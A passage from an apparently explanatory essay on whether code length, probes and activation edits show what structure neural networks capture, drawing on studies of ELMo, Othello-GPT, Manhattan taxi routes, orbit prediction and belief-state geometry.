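| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random control labels than on the real ones. This makes sense because a control label depends only on the word, while the part of speech of "run" also depends on the sentence. But the code for the control labels was much longer, since the probe had to learn them word by word. The variational code led to the same conclusion. Its training method removes unnecessary units from the probe, which started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. It kept 33 and 49 units in the two layers for the real labels, and 214 and 137 for the control labels.

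Code length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the probe's settings. Across ten settings at layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control labels in eight, while code length was always shorter for the real labels. The two codes gave similar results, unlike in Blier and Ollivier's experiments with images. Voita and Titov suspect that the earlier gap was due to the particular variational method used.

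They then compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained layer 0 but had random weights above it, using more tasks and a different collection of texts. The table gives results for layer 1, again as online code lengths in thousands of bits.

| Property | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Code, trained | Code, random | Code, layer 0 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 | 462 |
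| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Who did what to whom | 91.9% | 84.4% | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 | 60 |

For part of speech, the two networks differ by only about two percentage points in accuracy, but the code for the random network is about 50 per cent longer. The last column shows how much the random layers contribute. They shorten the code for part of speech by 168,000 bits, which is 62 per cent of the reduction that the trained layer achieves. For types of phrase, the figure is only 12 per cent. Much of the part-of-speech information that a probe extracts therefore comes from mixing in the neighbouring words, which random weights can do, while information about phrases becomes easy to extract mainly through training.

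The trained network does not always give the shorter code. At layer 2, its variational code for whether two phrases refer to the same thing was slightly longer than the random network's, even though the probe was more accurate on the trained network.

### Properties that are easy to extract but unused

A network's activations can't hold more information about a property than its input does. Description-length probing is therefore useful for measuring how easily a particular kind of probe can extract the property, and a different kind of probe might give a different result.

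A property that is hard to extract may still be important to the network. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. A network that worked this way could use a property at every step, while an ordinary probe would find no trace of it. The paper adds that such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason real networks use simpler formats.

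Conversely, a network may not use a property that is easy to extract. A probe could identify parts of speech with 95.7 per cent accuracy from the randomised version of ELMo, although its random layers had not been trained to use grammar. The recipient in the coding game uses the activations, but the network may not, so Yetman's distinction between carrying information and using it also applies to description-length probes.

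How much of the variance in activations a property accounts for is also a poor guide to its importance. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network trained to report two features of its input. The easy feature could be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one was a complicated combination of them. The network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance in activations across inputs and the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

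This is partly because the network learned the easy feature first. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not disappear. Another reason is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which can spread it over many directions in the activations.

Lossy compression may therefore discard a feature that half the network's task depends on. The dictionary for GPT-2 discussed earlier leaves 7 per cent of the variance unexplained, which is more than the hard feature accounts for here. Comparisons between networks can mislead for the same reason. The activations of a network trained on both features looked very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those of networks trained only on the hard one.

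### Othello-GPT

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by editing its activations. The best-known test of this kind used Othello-GPT, a network introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the last few moves alone are usually not enough to tell which moves are legal next.

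Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves such as "C5" and "D6", with no information about the rules or the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. On games it could not have seen, this copy's error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

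These results show that the network has access to the rules but don't show how it applies them. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20 per cent of the squares. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7 per cent at the network's best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

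*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that a nonlinear probe may itself have computed the board state. The result for the untrained network is evidence against this, but a trained network might just store the moves in a form that makes the board state easier to compute.

Editing the activations provides stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the edit at several successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most likely moves and counted the moves wrongly included or left out.

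After the edit, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, while its predictions from before the edit would have averaged 2.68. In another test, which used edited boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These positions could not have appeared in training, so the network can't have memorized what usually followed them.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was enough if they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. The probe then classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for colours. Working out a disc's colour from its owner also requires knowing whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on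 White's. A linear probe can't combine these two facts.

The code length a description-length probe gives depends heavily on the type of probe and on how the property is labelled. With a linear probe, the same activations would give a short code for whether each disc belongs to the player about to move and a much longer one for its colour, even though either can be worked out from the other once we know whose turn it is.

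The linear probe also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a scaled copy of a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also remove a disc from the encoded board, which left 0.02 errors.

### Later challenges to the Othello results

Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer of OthelloGPT at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first at which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predicted moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one at which the probes read the full board, and this became more common towards the end. The usual account, later summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is therefore incomplete. In that account,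 the network first updates its encoding of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

The network may use shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet editing the encoded board changed its predictions in these positions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. It therefore seems to use the board together with something else. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong edit can overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the output, so an edit can show that an encoded property affects the output but not that it is the only influence. These edits also do not show how the network works out the board, which might involve one general procedure or many separate rules for a few squares each.

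Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes can pick up accidental correlations and do not show how information is arranged across the whole network. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The activations matched closely, in some cases even when the mapping method had no information about which activations came from the same position. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence that the models learn the layout of the board. A close match shows that the models have something in common, but further evidence is needed to show that it is the board.

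In their results, every model trained on the full set of random games made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time when asked for one move, but had error rates between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when asked for two consecutive moves. If a model kept an accurate board and updated it after its own first move, its error rate should roughly double, but the rates rose at least 28-fold.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) raises a different challenge by examining how networks generalise when they are trained further on a new task. In Othello, two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves. A network trained only to predict moves gains little from distinguishing them at that point, although the difference may matter later in the game. The paper describes a network that was trained on a million games and then trained further to report the board. The results suggest that such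 networks tend to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike. This is compatible with the success of the probes, because the activations may contain the full board even if the network relies more readily on a cruder classification when it learns something new.

The training data matter too. The network that Li and colleagues trained on about 110,000 championship games made illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best nonlinear probes misread 9.4 per cent of the board's squares. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested networks by forcing them to depart from their preferred moves. The one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. A probe can therefore read most of the board from a network whose play is not robust.

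### The complexity of the activations themselves

Description-length probes require a researcher to choose a property in advance. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how far a network's activations are built from reusable parts, as the meaning of "red square" is built from the meanings of "red" and "square". The measure is based on K(Z), where Z is a table of the network's activations for many inputs.

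They assume that the shortest program for printing Z has a particular form. It describes each row of activations with a "sentence" made of discrete symbols, which need not correspond to words in any human language. A function f turns each sentence into a row of activations, and the program then corrects any errors. If W is the list of sentences and p is a probability model for compressing them, then

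K(Z) = K(p) + K(W|p) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f).

The last two terms are the cost of getting from the sentences to the activations, K(Z|W). Elmoznino and colleagues define compositionality as

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W).

The score is high if the activations are complex but a simple function can build them from the right parts.

Suppose a network responds to pictures of objects that come in ten shapes, ten colours and ten sizes. Each of the 1,000 combinations produces 30 activations, stored at 10 bits each. If the activations for different combinations are unrelated, f has to be a table with 1,000 entries of 300 bits. If ten activations depend only on shape, ten only on colour and ten only on size, 30 entries of 100 bits are enough. In both cases, the sentences for 10,000 pictures take about 10 bits each. These figures ignore the small number of bits needed to describe p and assume that there are no errors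 to correct.

| | Unrelated activations | Activations built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Function f | 300,000 bits | 3,000 bits |
| Sentences | 100,000 bits | 100,000 bits |
| Total, K(Z) | 400,000 bits | 103,000 bits |
| Compositionality, C(Z) | 1.3 | 34 |

The activations built from parts are simpler overall, but they get a much higher score because f is so short. The score also depends on how many pictures we record. With 100,000 pictures, it would rise from 34 to about 334, even though the network would be the same. So scores are comparable only when they come from similar numbers of inputs.

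The assumption about the shortest program is a more serious problem. Elmoznino and colleagues justify it by saying that compositional activations are the ones that can be compressed this way, but we want to find out whether a network's activations are compositional. The shortest program might instead contain the network's weights and run the network on the inputs, especially if the network is small and the inputs are easy to list. In that case, the best program of the assumed form gives only an upper bound on K(Z), and its symbols need not correspond to anything in the network. Activations that vary smoothly also fit the assumption badly, because discrete symbols can only approximate them.

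Nobody can compute C(Z) exactly in general. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated it for artificial data they had generated with known programs, but did not estimate it for the activations of a trained network. On the artificial data, it mostly behaved as one would expect. For example, it fell when the meaning of a word depended more on its neighbours.

For real data, the researchers used an easier version in which the sentences are given, and estimated K(Z|W) with an online code. In one experiment, pairs of artificial agents invented a language to identify objects. The language scored about 1, the lowest possible value, so knowing the sentences did not make the objects easier to describe. The score was higher when the researchers periodically reset the agents and trained them on the previous generation's sentences, which favours languages that are easy to learn.

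Even a reliable estimate of C(Z) would not show that a network uses the parts. In the example with shapes and colours, later layers might not use the ten activations that encode colour.

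## What code length shows about access to global structure

A network that compresses text almost as well as possible does not necessarily have access to almost all the structure in the text, even though access to a structure shows in a network's predictions and better predictions give shorter codes. A short calculation shows why.

In one simple language, each string is n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb, where n is at least 1 and has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Half the strings are ab, a quarter are aabb, and so on. Every string starts with an a, so the first symbol takes no bits. After each a, another a and the first b are equally likely, so the next symbol takes 1 bit. After the first b, a model that has counted the a's can predict the rest of the string with certainty, including where it ends, so the rest takes no bits. The string aaabbb takes 3 bits, and the average string takes 2, because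 the average value of n is 2.

A model that uses only the previous symbol predicts equally well through the first b. After that, the previous symbol is always b, which is followed equally often by another b and by the end of the string, so each b adds 1 bit. The string aaabbb takes 6 bits, and the average string takes 4. Only a third of the strings this model generates would have equal numbers of a's and b's.

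Suppose one of these strings appears in a document that takes 1,000 bits to encode. Missing the rule adds 2 bits, or about 0.2 per cent. A small gain elsewhere, such as in spelling, could easily offset that, as with the culprit's name in the detective story.

A longer window makes the problem harder to detect. A model that sees the last 20 symbols can get every string with n below 10 right, and these make up 511 of every 512 strings. On longer strings it needs 2 bits more than the counting model on average, so lacking the general rule adds only about 0.004 bits per string overall. To detect the difference, we would have to test the model on long strings, which the source rarely produces.

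### Code length and the amount of context

One way to isolate global structure is to have a model predict the same passage while varying how much of the preceding text it sees. If text contained no dependencies longer than 100 characters, providing more than 100 would not shorten an ideal code. Claude Shannon tried this in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. He thought their uncertainty levelled off after about 100 letters, though Hilberg later argued that the same data fitted a continuing decline.

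In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the test with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, the code length per character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest they tried. On poetry, it seemed to level off. They attribute part of the decline to tokens that become almost certain once the model has seen enough text, and the rest to a gradual fall in uncertainty about the other tokens.

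The four models' code lengths differed most with fewer than 100 characters of context, although three of them were almost identical beyond 1,000. Scheibner and colleagues infer that a model can compress long texts well while missing some of the short-range structure created by spelling and grammar. A low total code length can therefore hide a failure to capture local structure as well as global structure. When the researchers trained one of the models themselves, its code length with short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its code length with long contexts fell much more slowly.

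Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended the test to books and scientific papers of up to 131,008 tokens. Code length varied many times more between documents than it did with context, so they compared scores for the same passage with different amounts of preceding text. Every doubling of the context shortened the code, though by less each time. They also measured how much the text before a given point helps to predict an equal amount of text after it. This grew roughly as passage length to the power of 0.6, so adjacent passages ten times as long share about four times as much information.

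In these tests, larger models had shorter codes, but code length fell in much the same way for larger and smaller models as context grew. A shorter total code length therefore does not by itself show that a model uses distant text better.

A falling curve doesn't show which dependencies a model uses. A reader who learns from the first pages that a document is a Victorian legal contract can predict its vocabulary better throughout, without connecting any clause to the definition it relies on. Scheibner and colleagues consider an explanation of this kind, in which more context helps to identify a hidden variable that affects the whole text. They reply that, because the curve doesn't level off, knowing the variable would have to leave very little uncertainty, less than half a bit per character. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers a related explanation for the same measurements,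 assuming that at long distances context helps mainly by reducing uncertainty about the text's effective grammar.

### Shuffling distant text

The average number of bits per token may fall as the context grows even when there is nothing to learn from distant text. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, gave two language models sequences of random tokens and measured their perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. Perplexity fell as the context grew, at a rate comparable to that for real text, probably because the models came to assign less probability to ordinary sentences.

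Barenholtz therefore compared two versions of the context, one intact and one with the same tokens in random order. On random sequences, the order made almost no difference. On ten collections of writing and speech in seven languages, the intact version helped more up to about 1,000 tokens, the longest context tested. The benefit of each additional token fell roughly in inverse proportion to its distance, so the tokens between 100 and 1,000 places back contributed about as much in total as those between 10 and 100.

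When Barenholtz shuffled whole sentences but kept the words within each sentence in order, the shuffling had almost no effect beyond about 100 tokens. Most of the long-range benefit came from the content of the earlier sentences rather than their order. This gives little support to the idea that the models follow a plot or an argument, where the order of events matters. But the result is an average over many passages, so it could hide a few tokens that depend heavily on order.

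Lufkin and colleagues point out that language models have learned from unscrambled text, so scrambling all of the context may worsen their predictions for reasons other than lost information. The same objection applies to Barenholtz's comparison. Lufkin and colleagues used a milder test, which cut the context into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and rearranged all but the one nearest the text being predicted. The context then helped less in predicting that text, and it helped less as the chunks got smaller.

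Earlier models used distant text much less. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) reports that shuffling words more than 50 tokens back had no effect on LSTMs, the recurrent networks common before transformers. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), Sun, Krishna and colleagues tested a transformer with a context of about 8,000 tokens on old books. Its overall perplexity hardly changed when they added context beyond the nearest 2,000 tokens or shuffled distant words.

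Yet some clear cases of access did not show up in the average. Words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier became easier to predict as the context grew. In one novel, the model had to predict the numeral in the heading "Chapter V". In a version of the bank-statement test, Sun and colleagues changed the previous heading, 2,300 tokens earlier, from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", and the loss on that numeral rose by more than 10. One numeral makes almost no difference to the average for a novel, but this result is better evidence of access than the average, because the prediction changed when a particular distant fact changed.

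### Scoring the symbols that depend on the structure

If only a few symbols depend on a global rule, we can score those symbols separately. In the strings of a's and b's, the two models differ only in how well they predict what follows each b. The counting model needs no bits for those symbols, while the model that sees only the previous symbol needs 2 bits per string.

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) describes a case where a language model's perplexity on arithmetic texts fell sharply, yet the model predicted the answers worse than random guessing would. The model, Llama 2 7B, was designed for texts of up to 4,096 tokens. On arithmetic texts of 16,384 tokens, a technique for extending its range reduced its perplexity from over 100 to 15.38. With the technique, its perplexity on the digits of the answers was about 16, or about 4 bits per token, compared with 10, or 3.3 bits,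 for guessing digits at random.

Choosing which tokens to score is harder with ordinary text. A measure called LongPPL uses a reference model to choose them. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains that this model predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only a nearby chunk. LongPPL counts only the tokens that are clearly easier to predict from all the preceding text, and leaves out those that remain hard even then. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that several studies found no correlation between ordinary perplexity on long texts and how well models understood them. LongPPL, by contrast, correlated strongly with performance on long-context tasks.

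The choice of reference model limits what LongPPL can detect. If the reference model can't count, it won't predict the b's any better from the whole string than from part of it, so LongPPL will leave out the symbols that would show whether another model can count.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that average code length can hide an error almost completely. They consider a common type of transformer whose task is to copy a string of bits. Suppose such a network can confidently copy a string of zeros of any length. The effect of any one bit on its output shrinks as the string grows, so at some length it will fail to copy a similar string, such as one that ends in a single 1. Yet the average code lengths per bit for the two strings become almost equal. For example, if the network gives the final 1 a probability of 1 in 1,000,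 encoding it takes about 10 bits, but in a string of 1,000 bits this adds only about 0.01 bits to the average. Tests on a small transformer and on Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, though the Gemma results were noisy.

Code length can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose two models answer questions that have two possible answers, and each model always assigns the same probability to its top answer.

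| | Correct answers | Probability given to preferred answer | Average code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident model | 90% | 99.9% | 1.00 bits |
| Cautious model | 80% | 80% | 0.72 bits |

The overconfident model gets more answers right but has the longer code, because each of its mistakes adds about 10 bits. Veličković and colleagues show more generally that a more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to justify its confidence. A long code may therefore result from misplaced confidence rather than a lack of access to the structure.

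### Networks trained to have short descriptions

Over 1,000 strings, the model with a window of 20 symbols needs only about 4 bits more than the model that counts, so prediction alone gives little reason to prefer counting. A two-part code provides another reason because it includes the length of the model, L(M). A list of what to expect in every possible window takes many more bits than an instruction to count, so the counting model can have the shorter total code even if the training data hardly ever require counting.

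In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained networks to minimise this kind of total. Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and carry an internal state forward. Theirs learned the strings of a's and b's, strings with equal numbers of three different letters, strings with as many c's as a's and b's combined, and addition. Many of the networks were 100 per cent accurate and small enough for the researchers to work out how they operated. The researchers could then prove that these networks would be right for inputs of any length, which testing can't show because every test set has a longest string.

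The results depend on how simplicity is measured. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a later experiment, from *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), that trained LSTMs on the strings of a's and b's. The networks failed to learn the correct rule when training penalised the absolute values of the weights or their squares, even when adjusting the weights could have produced a perfect solution. Of the objectives tested, only description length had the correct network as a minimum. This is possible because a large weight can have a short description. For example, a weight of exactly 1,000 takes few bits to write down but adds a million to a penalty based on squares.

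The 2021 networks failed on a harder language, that of correctly nested brackets of two kinds. The string ([]) belongs to this language but ([)] does not, so a network has to remember which brackets are still open and in what order they were opened. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* attributes this failure to the limits of the search. As with K, failing to find a short description does not show that none exists.

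These experiments are the best case for inferring access from description length. The successful networks found the rule, and including L(M) helps explain why. But the loss of an ordinary language model leaves out L(M), so we can't assume that a low loss comes from a similarly general rule.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* examines domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street map. It proves that a model that allows exactly the legal next moves in every state has recovered all the rules. But a model can be nearly perfect at this and still miss many of the rules.

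The paper's example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that chooses a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of board states, because the columns are rarely full.

For a more realistic test, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they modelled as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal next turn, and 97 per cent of the routes the first network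 produced between new pairs of intersections were the shortest possible.

Two further tests compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network should accept the same directions after both. If the intersections or destinations differ, it should recognise continuations that are legal in one case but not the other. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

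| Training routes | Intersection read by a probe | Same situation treated alike | Different situations told apart | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest after random changes | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The first two networks had access to the usual routes but not to enough of the map to recover from a wrong turn. A linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations, so they didn't fail simply because they lacked information about where they were. Queloz and Beckmann observe that when people succeed only under routine conditions, we take this as evidence that they don't understand what they are doing. By that standard, the networks' failures on detours are much stronger evidence against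 understanding than their legal turns are for it.

The network trained on random walks is harder to judge. The map it seemed to be following, reconstructed from its routes, included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Random mistakes can't explain this, because adding mistakes at the same rate to correct routes gave a map much closer to the real one. Yet the network handled detours very well, with 74 per cent of its routes valid even when each turn had a 75 per cent chance of being replaced at random.

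The test of whether the network treated the same situation alike after different routes is also very strict. It counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. A network that gives an illegal turn 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after another fails, although the difference barely affects its behaviour. The researchers also tried other thresholds. Giving 1 per cent to illegal turns adds only about 0.015 bits to the code for a legal one, so such errors would barely change code length. This network seems to have had access to most of the map, but not to a consistent version of it.

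In tests, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but it treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21 per cent of the time.

### Orbits and forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* applies its further-training test to orbits as well as Othello. If a network predicts orbits by using Newton's laws, it should learn to predict forces from a few examples, because the force on a planet follows from quantities those laws already involve.

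Vafa and colleagues simulated planets in 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict their positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. They then trained it further on 1 per cent of the forces in our own solar system, but its predictions for the remaining forces were poor.

For a larger test, they trained the network on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass, and did not include distance. The program recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison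 model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

This is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning Newton's laws. Kepler's laws are enough to predict these positions, since the simulated planets do not pull on each other and each follows an ellipse. A code that described each orbit by its ellipse could be as short as one based on forces, so we could not tell from code length which of the two a network used.

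The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the other model received the planets' masses and the network did not. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. A network that has seen only positions has little chance of working out the size of the force on an unfamiliar planet. This does not explain the poor results for our own solar system, where the network could have learned about each planet from the forces it received.

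A simpler test avoids this problem. An agent moves left or right, or stays still, on a line of five positions, and the network has to predict its moves. After training, all five kinds of network the researchers tried chose legal moves 100 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained the networks on new tasks whose answers depended only on the agent's position, and scored how far each network treated the same positions alike and different positions differently. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no useful tendency either way.

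| Network | Same positions treated alike | Different positions told apart |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.27 | 0.74 |

Two networks that predict equally well can therefore generalise very differently. But a low score does not show that a network lacks the structure altogether. The network may track the agent's position when predicting moves and still fail to use that information when it learns something new from a few examples.

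### Beliefs about a hidden generator

In some artificial tasks, we can work out what an ideal predictor should keep track of and then look for it in a network's activations. Suppose a machine has two hidden modes. In the first, it prints the letter a 90 per cent of the time and b otherwise, and in the second it does the reverse. After each letter, it has a 10 per cent chance of switching modes. An observer starts with no idea which mode the machine is in. After seeing an a, the observer should be 90 per cent sure that it came from the first mode. Because the machine may then switch, the observer should be only 82 per cent sure that the next letter will come from the first mode. If that letter is also an a, the observer should be about 98 per cent sure that it came from the first mode.

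These probabilities are the observer's belief state. We can plot every belief on a line if there are two modes, or inside a triangle whose corners stand for certainty if there are three. For some machines, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at ever smaller scales.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether a network trained only to predict the next symbol contains this pattern. The residual stream is the set of activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. A linear projection of the final residual stream, similar to a linear probe, produced a picture that closely resembled the predicted fractal. The match was closer when the prediction loss was lower.

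This result supports the view that learning to compress data can lead a network to encode the hidden process that generated the data. How strongly the result supports this view depends on the machine. In the example with two modes, the probability that the next letter is *a* equals 0.1 plus 0.8 times the observer's belief that the machine is in the first mode. Anyone who can predict the correct probability can therefore calculate the belief, so finding the belief in the network's activations adds little to what its predictions already show.

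The strings of a's and b's allow a stronger test. After both aaab and aaaab, a model that counts assigns probability 1 to b as the next symbol, but it predicts two more b's in total after the first string and three after the second. If a network's activations differ in a way that reflects those numbers, the network carries information about the rule before that information affects its next prediction. Replacing the activations for "two more" with those for "three more" would then show whether the network also uses the information.

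### Networks with the same outputs

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) challenges the assumption that a network's internal representations improve as the network gets better at its task. Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network spreads the information it uses for one ability across separate, redundant pieces. It is entangled if those pieces interfere with behaviour that should be independent of them.

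Two networks might draw the same symmetrical face. One stores the left half and reflects it to make the right half, and the other stores the two halves separately. Their outputs are identical, so any given code assigns them the same length. If we changed how the first network draws the left eye, the right eye would change too. In the second network, the same edit might change only the left eye, or it might also distort the mouth.

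*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that, in general, two representations can agree on everything we observe but respond differently to interventions. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of a mental model, but in this case two very different models produce the same compression.

The argument does not show that networks in general have fractured representations, which Kumar and colleagues present as a hypothesis. The networks that Lan and colleagues trained show that a search for short descriptions can produce tidy mechanisms. Compression might also still distinguish the two face networks. The one that reflects half of the face could in principle have a much shorter description than the one that stores both halves, so the code length of the weights might differ even though the code length of the outputs can't tell them apart. With ordinary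 training, however, irrelevant detail in the weights may hide the difference.
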